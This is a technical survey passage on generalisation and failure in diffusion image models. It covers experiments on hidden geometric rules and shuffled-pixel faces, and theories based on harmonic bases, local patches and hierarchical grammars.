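An image can look right in every part and still break a rule that relates the parts. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such errors in the large text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which produced shadows that did not match the position of the sun and mirrors that showed the wrong reflection.

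To measure such errors, they trained diffusion models on simple pictures with known rules. One set shows the sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The sun is a horizontal distance l₁ from the pole and a height h₁ above its top, the pole has height h₂ and the shadow has length l₂. Light travels in a straight line, so

l₁h₂ = l₂h₁.

The four numbers would give a four-dimensional family of pictures if they could vary independently, but under this rule any three determine the fourth, so the valid pictures form a three-dimensional surface inside that family. A model can learn what suns, poles and shadows look like, and so produce pictures close to the family, but still miss the surface. A picture whose shadow is slightly too long differs from a valid picture in only a few pixels.

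Each of the four sets of pictures also had a looser rule. In one set, for example, the sun and shadow had to lie on opposite sides of the pole. Of all the generated pictures that contained the required parts, only one broke a looser rule. This count excludes the 25% to 42% of pictures that lacked a required part or had one that the program could not recognise.

For each exact rule, Han and colleagues fitted a straight line to the quantities it relates. A value of 1 in the table means a perfect fit, and the training pictures came close to 1.

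| Exact rule | Ordinary sampling | With guidance | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, top of pole and end of shadow in line | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lengths of two rectangles proportional to distance | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Radii of two circles in the ratio √2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Sides of two squares in the ratio 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the sun and shadow pictures, only 10 of 2,000 samples came within 1% of the exact ratio. None of the ten was a near-copy of a training picture, so the model could produce new pictures that satisfied the rule, but not reliably. Larger training sets, higher resolution and other architectures gave the same pattern.

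Guidance and filtering both used classifiers trained to recognise pictures that break the exact rule but obey the looser one. The two methods helped only a little. The classifiers were right only 60% to 80% of the time, and building them requires knowing the rule in advance, which is rarely possible for photographs.

Han and colleagues also prove that a simple network keeps a constant error when the sizes of two image patches must add up to 1. However, their network computes each patch's score from that patch alone, so it cannot compare the two sizes and could not enforce the rule however long it trained. Real image networks combine information from different patches, so the theorem does not explain why they fail.

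### Which assumptions fail

The theorems on concentration near the support allow large errors in the score, as long as they are smaller than the pull towards the support. Suppose two thin pieces of data are 1 apart and a sample lies between them, 0.4 from the nearer one. At σ = 0.01, the exact score there has magnitude of about 0.4/σ², or 4,000. A network that has smoothed out the jump in the score between the pieces may give a value near zero. Its error is then also about 4,000 and grows like 1/σ² as the noise falls.

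The theorem of Li and colleagues requires the error to grow more slowly than that. Alieva and colleagues allow an error of up to half the true score, but here the error is as large as the score itself. Pidstrigach's condition also fails if samples have any chance of staying in the gap, because the squared error along their paths adds up without limit. Pidstrigach's theorem allows a target with separate pieces, so the gap alone doesn't rule it out. An error so far from the data adds almost nothing to the training loss, but a sample can reach the gap earlier, when the noise is still wide enough to make it a plausible location.

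The support theorems are not useful for Gaussian clusters, because the true density is positive everywhere and no sample can leave the support. Hallucinations occur there because the model puts too much probability in regions that should be almost empty.

These theorems don't cover adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, because those models do not sample by following a score. They are limited because they generate samples by applying one function that can stretch its input only by a bounded amount. A diffusion sampler with an exact score avoids that limit as the noise goes to zero, because its total stretch can grow without bound.

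Other failures come from how people use a trained model. External guidance adds a push to the score, and a strong enough push can outweigh the pull towards the data. Most of the proofs also assume infinitely small steps, while some samplers take only one or a few large ones.

With hidden rules, the theorems apply to the thinner manifold, so the error must also be small in the directions that break the rule. Suppose the nearest valid picture is at a distance of 1, the same as changing one pixel from black to white. At σ = 0.01, the exact score has a pull towards that picture of magnitude about 10,000, so a model that leaves the shadow too long must be missing nearly all of this pull. At σ = 1, the same mistake lowers the log-density by only about 0.5, so the rule has little influence while the sampler settles the overall layout. The network has to correct the shadow later, in a direction normal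 to the thinner manifold but tangent to the larger one. If it treats that direction as free variation, its samples can concentrate on the larger manifold as the theorems describe and still break the rule.

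## Explanations from the network: local patches, adaptive bases and new combinations

A network's design partly determines which directions it treats as free variation. Many image generators use *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Some researchers attribute new samples to this design, and others attribute them to regularities among neighbouring pixels or to rules for combining parts. None of these explanations requires whole images to lie near a single low-dimensional manifold.

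### Networks trained on separate sets of faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on faces from CelebA, giving each network in a pair a separate set with no images in common. Before training, they reduced the images to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. Each denoiser was a 7.6-million-parameter *U-Net*, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions. Both networks in a pair then generated images from the same starting noise.

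With 1 to 100 faces per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set, so the outputs differed. With 1,000 faces, the outputs resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the faces in either training set. At that size, each network's error on new faces equalled its error on training faces.

The agreement was not perfect, since from some starting noise the two sampling paths separated about halfway and ended at different faces. The overall pattern was the same for photographs of bedrooms and for a convolutional network with only 700,000 parameters. For bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 images per set were enough. The number needed rose with resolution, but less than proportionally to image size. It presumably also depends on training time, since Bonnaire and colleagues found that longer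 training leads to copying.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as this agreement, which leaves open whether the networks share an error. They prove that the KL divergence between the data and the model is at most the integral, over all noise levels σ, of

(network's squared error − ideal denoiser's squared error) / σ³.

A small enough excess error would therefore guarantee the right distribution. But nobody knows the ideal denoiser for photographs, so nobody can compute the excess.

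Maillard and Goldt found that linear models could agree without having learned an important direction, and they looked for the same problem in face images. A few coarse patterns account for most of the variance in images, and two models easily agree on those. To reduce their influence, Maillard and Goldt split each image into waves of different frequencies, rescaled every wave to the same variance, and looked for the strongest remaining correlation. Separate sets of faces abruptly began to give the same correlation once they reached a certain size. Scrambling the positions of the waves destroyed this correlation, but linear models trained on the scrambled sets agreed with each other as well as before. The same abrupt change appeared in images from trained diffusion models, including images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated.

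One missing direction hardly changes the KL divergence either. Suppose Gaussian data have variance 5 in one direction and variance 1 in 3,071 others. A model with variance 1 in every direction has a divergence of 1.2 nats, or 0.0004 per coordinate.

### Waves that follow the image's contours

To find the bias behind the agreement, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how a denoiser responds to small changes in its input. Near a noisy image y, the network acts like a matrix, and its output is approximately

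f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

The eₖ are patterns at right angles to each other, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the amount of pattern k in the noisy image, and λₖ is the fraction of it that the network keeps. If a pattern has strength c in the clean image, the best fraction to keep is c²/(c² + σ²). This is 0.9 when the pattern is three times as strong as the noise and 0.1 when it is a third as strong. For the ideal denoiser, the average sum of these fractions equals the squared error divided by σ², which is the effective dimension that Guth and colleagues measured.

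In a network trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of each face and across its smooth areas. The network kept less of the finer waves. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such patterns *geometry-adaptive harmonic bases* and propose that networks are biased towards them whatever the data.

They first tested this on images for which such waves are known to be nearly the best basis. These images have smooth regions separated by smooth edges, with smoothness measured by the number of derivatives, α. As the noise level σ shrinks, the best possible squared error falls in proportion to σ^(2α/(α+1)), and trained networks closely matched this rate. Dividing the error by σ² gives an effective dimension that grows like σ^(−2/(α+1)). Reducing the noise tenfold multiplies this dimension by 2.5 when α is 4 and by 4.6 when α is 2. If the images lay on a k-dimensional manifold,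 the effective dimension would level off at k. The networks can therefore come close to the optimum on data that have no fixed low dimension.

The networks did worse, relative to the optimum, on a true low-dimensional manifold. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 images of a disc whose position, size and two grey levels varied, which makes five dimensions. At low noise, the ideal denoiser keeps only the five tangent directions, for a squared error of 5σ². The trained network kept these directions but also kept waves along the disc's edge and across the background. The number of extra waves grew as the noise fell, so the error shrank more slowly than σ². A network that keeps noise in these extra directions hasn't fully learned the manifold. Similar waves appeared for a two-dimensional family of sine patterns and for a single face at different brightnesses.

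In the most informative test for the manifold account, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random rearrangement for every face. This preserves the distance between any two images, so the shuffled faces have the same intrinsic dimension, reach and density as the originals. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on both, but the trained network did much worse on the shuffled faces. Intrinsic geometry alone therefore cannot explain how well these networks learn faces. Smoothing the score with a Gaussian window that is equally wide in every direction cannot explain it either, because shuffling the pixels does not change the effect of this smoothing.

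Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that their theory lacks a formal definition of the class of bases that networks tend to use. They suggest that convolutions produce the waves and that the network's nonlinear steps adapt them to contours, but they do not derive this. Without such a definition, it is hard to predict which new kinds of data a network will learn well.

### Patchworks of training images

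Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive a convolutional network's output from two constraints. *Locality* means that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. *Equivariance* means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the same rule applies at every position. They then find the function that minimises the training loss under both constraints. For the noising used here, its output at pixel q is

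m(x, t) at q = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(−‖x_q − pⱼ‖² / 2t).

Here x_q is the patch of the noisy image around q, the pⱼ are all the patches of that size in the training set, and cⱼ is the central pixel of pⱼ. This is the formula for copying the training set, with patches in place of whole images. Distant pixels can therefore move towards patches from different training images, producing a patchwork.

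Kamb and Ganguli prove that if sampling converges, every pixel ends with the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel must then have the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this rule, as do many other patterns. If opposite edges of the image join up, there are about 4.9 million such striped pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, counting the two plain images. Whether the others are valid depends on the source of the training images, and they are all errors if it produces only plain ones.

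Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by comparing its outputs with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 across handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. Manifold theorems make no comparable predictions about individual images.

The theory does not predict the patch size. Kamb and Ganguli fitted it to the trained networks at each noise level and found that it shrinks from a large part of the image to under about 5 pixels late in sampling. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which puts several patch models into one framework, also describes the patch size as manually tuned.

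The small patches used late in sampling may explain why generated images have extra limbs. When the patches are only a few pixels wide, one part of a picture can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere. The theory's pictures of clothing included trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the trained networks made the same mistakes when started from the same noise.

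The theory fits less well when a network has *self-attention*, layers that let every part of an image influence every other part. For a CIFAR-10 network with such layers, the theory's median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions from the empirical score. In the largest group of images, the network produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a similar but less coherent patchwork. Kamb and Ganguli have no quantitative account of how attention produces this coherence. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies locality and equivariance to discrete data and also leaves attention to future work.

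### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the data make denoisers local. They start from the *Wiener filter*, the best denoiser whose output is a linear function of its input. It splits an image into the dataset's principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and keeps a fraction v/(v + σ²) of each, where v is the variance along that component. The fraction has the same form as in the harmonic bases, but the Wiener filter uses the same components for every image.

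In varied photographs, coarse patterns have the most variance. At high noise, only those patterns survive, so each output pixel depends on a wide area of the input. At low noise, nearly all patterns survive, and each output pixel depends mainly on the same pixel in the input. The patch size therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as Kamb and Ganguli observed, and this happens even without convolutions. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) proves a version of this for Gaussian data whose statistics are the same at every position and whose variance falls with frequency as a power law.

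Lukoianov and colleagues then measured which input pixels affect each output pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a transformer showed similar local patterns, although the transformer's attention layers can connect any two parts of the image. On centred faces, the patterns depended on the pixel's position and were not always local. For example, they followed correlations between the two eyes.

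They also added a letter W, in a random colour, to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. At noise levels well below the strength of the W, the pixels that affected the output formed a W. So a convolutional network can learn a nonlocal dependence if the data contain one.

Their own model keeps the patch formula but uses the Wiener filter to choose the relevant pixels. The table shows how well this model and others predicted the images a trained U-Net generated from the same noise. An r² below 0 means the predictions were worse than a constant would be. The irregular patches come from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which combines local denoisers to imitate a trained network.

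| Prediction from | CIFAR-10 | Faces | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Irregular patches | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Pixels chosen from data statistics | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The scores for square patches are far below those Kamb and Ganguli reported, but the networks and procedures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even the best model here explains much less than a second trained network does, especially on digits.

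The shuffled faces complicate the argument that locality comes from the data. Shuffling moves related pixels apart but leaves the correlations between them intact, so the Wiener filter works equally well before and after. If only the data's statistics mattered, the U-Net should also have worked equally well on both. The W experiment added one simple non-local pattern, whereas shuffling made almost every relation between pixels non-local. The two results are compatible if the data determine which pixels are relevant and the network's design determines how easily it can learn them. Lukoianov and colleagues take a similar view in the revised version of their paper, where they describe the architecture's main role as capturing locality already in the data.

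One could test this further with a transformer that treats every pixel as a separate input and has to learn all the positions, so it has no built-in preference for the original order over the shuffled one. If it needed no more faces than a U-Net to generalise, built-in locality would be unnecessary.

### Learning rules from small parts to large ones

Patches explain how one picture can combine parts of different images, but not how a model learns which parts belong together. Okawa and colleagues used synthetic data to show that diffusion models can combine separate concepts in new ways. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) later extended this to data in which small parts form larger parts, which form still larger ones.

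Favero and colleagues use data from an artificial grammar. A symbol at the top level expands into s symbols at the level below, each of those into s more, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m possible expansions, all equally likely, and no two symbols share an expansion. They predict that learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about m^(ℓ+1) examples.

Suppose each level has 20 symbols, with s = 2, L = 3 and m = 10. The sequences are eight symbols long, and the grammar allows 200 million of them, under 1% of all possible sequences. Ignoring constants, a model needs about 100 examples to learn which pairs are valid, 1,000 to learn which groups of four are valid, and 10,000 for whole sequences. With 10,000 examples it could then generate any of the 200 million valid sequences, though it was trained on only one in 20,000 of them.

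A model needs less data if it can recognise interchangeable parts. Pairs that expand the same symbol occur in the same contexts, so the model can group them by comparing their surroundings. It can then treat each group as a single symbol and repeat the process one level up. Learning higher levels takes more data because the correlations that reveal them are weaker.

Favero and colleagues trained U-Nets on such data and checked 1,024 generated sequences against the rules at every level. The networks learned the lower levels first, and the number of examples they needed grew as predicted. But these U-Nets had one block per level and filters of width s, so their structure matched the grammar's. A network that had to learn the grouping might need more data.

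The theory predicts that a model with too little data or training produces samples that make sense locally but not as a whole. Favero and colleagues report that coherence extended over longer distances as training progressed, in both text and ImageNet photographs. Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), presents the same result.

This gives a second explanation for extra limbs. According to Kamb and Ganguli, they appear because the network uses patches that are too small late in sampling. According to Favero and colleagues, a model makes such global errors when it has not yet learned the higher-level rules. More training images should reduce the errors under the second explanation, but would do little under the first unless they also changed the patch size.

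### Regions without training examples

Whether a sample lies in an unsampled region depends on whether we compare whole images or patches. In the gravel example, each picture has 64 patches that vary independently, each in 10 ways, so the pictures form a 640-dimensional manifold. With a million training pictures, and ignoring constants, a new picture lies about 0.98 from the nearest training picture, but each of its patches lies only about 0.25 from the nearest training patch at the same position. If we count patches from all positions, there are 64 million, and the distance falls to about 0.17. A model that works patch by patch fills these small gaps between patches and so produces whole pictures that are far from any in the training set.

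Kamb and Ganguli's formula does not fill even small gaps between the pixel values in the training data. At zero noise, it copies every pixel from a training patch, so if the training images contain only black and white pixels, it never produces grey. Something else, such as score smoothing, has to supply the values in between.

A different risk is that a model may combine familiar features into images that the source never produces. Suppose a training set contains small dark discs, small light discs and large light discs, but no large dark ones. A model that handles size and shade separately can generate a large dark disc, even if no training image is close to it. This is correct if the source makes such discs. If it never does, the disc is an error, like the repeated shapes that Aithal and colleagues' model generated.

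The training set gives only limited evidence about which case applies. A combination that makes up about 0.06% of the true distribution would still be absent from one in twenty training sets of 5,000 examples. A model also cannot reject every absent combination, because most valid combinations are absent from a rich dataset.

None of these accounts explains how a model could produce a part unlike any it has seen, such as a disc larger than every disc in the training set. The grammar theory requires enough examples of every expansion, and the patch theory requires a matching patch.

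### Telling these accounts apart from the manifold account

The accounts are sometimes equivalent. On the disc images, the network's five leading patterns were the manifold's tangent directions, so keeping those patterns amounts to projecting onto the tangent space. If patches lie near a low-dimensional surface and combine freely, whole images also lie near a manifold, whose dimension is the sum of the patches' dimensions. The patch account then adds that a model can learn this manifold piece by piece.

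The disagreement is about why so few examples are enough. If the reason is low dimension, the number needed should depend on k, however the coordinates relate to each other, whereas if the reason is local structure, it should depend on the size of the parts. Shuffling the pixels of faces removed the local structure without changing k, and learning became much harder. The reverse test would add independent patches, which raises k but keeps the local structure. The number of training images at which two networks agree should then rise steeply with each added patch if low dimension is what matters, but hardly at all if locality is.

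Predicting individual images is weaker evidence than it seems. The Wiener filter uses only the training set's mean and covariance, and it can only turn Gaussian noise into Gaussian samples. Yet it predicted the U-Net's faces with an r² of 0.82, slightly better than square patches did. Much of the agreement must therefore come from coarse layout and shading, which a model can get right without capturing what makes a face valid. A more demanding test would compare only the details that the Wiener filter gets wrong.
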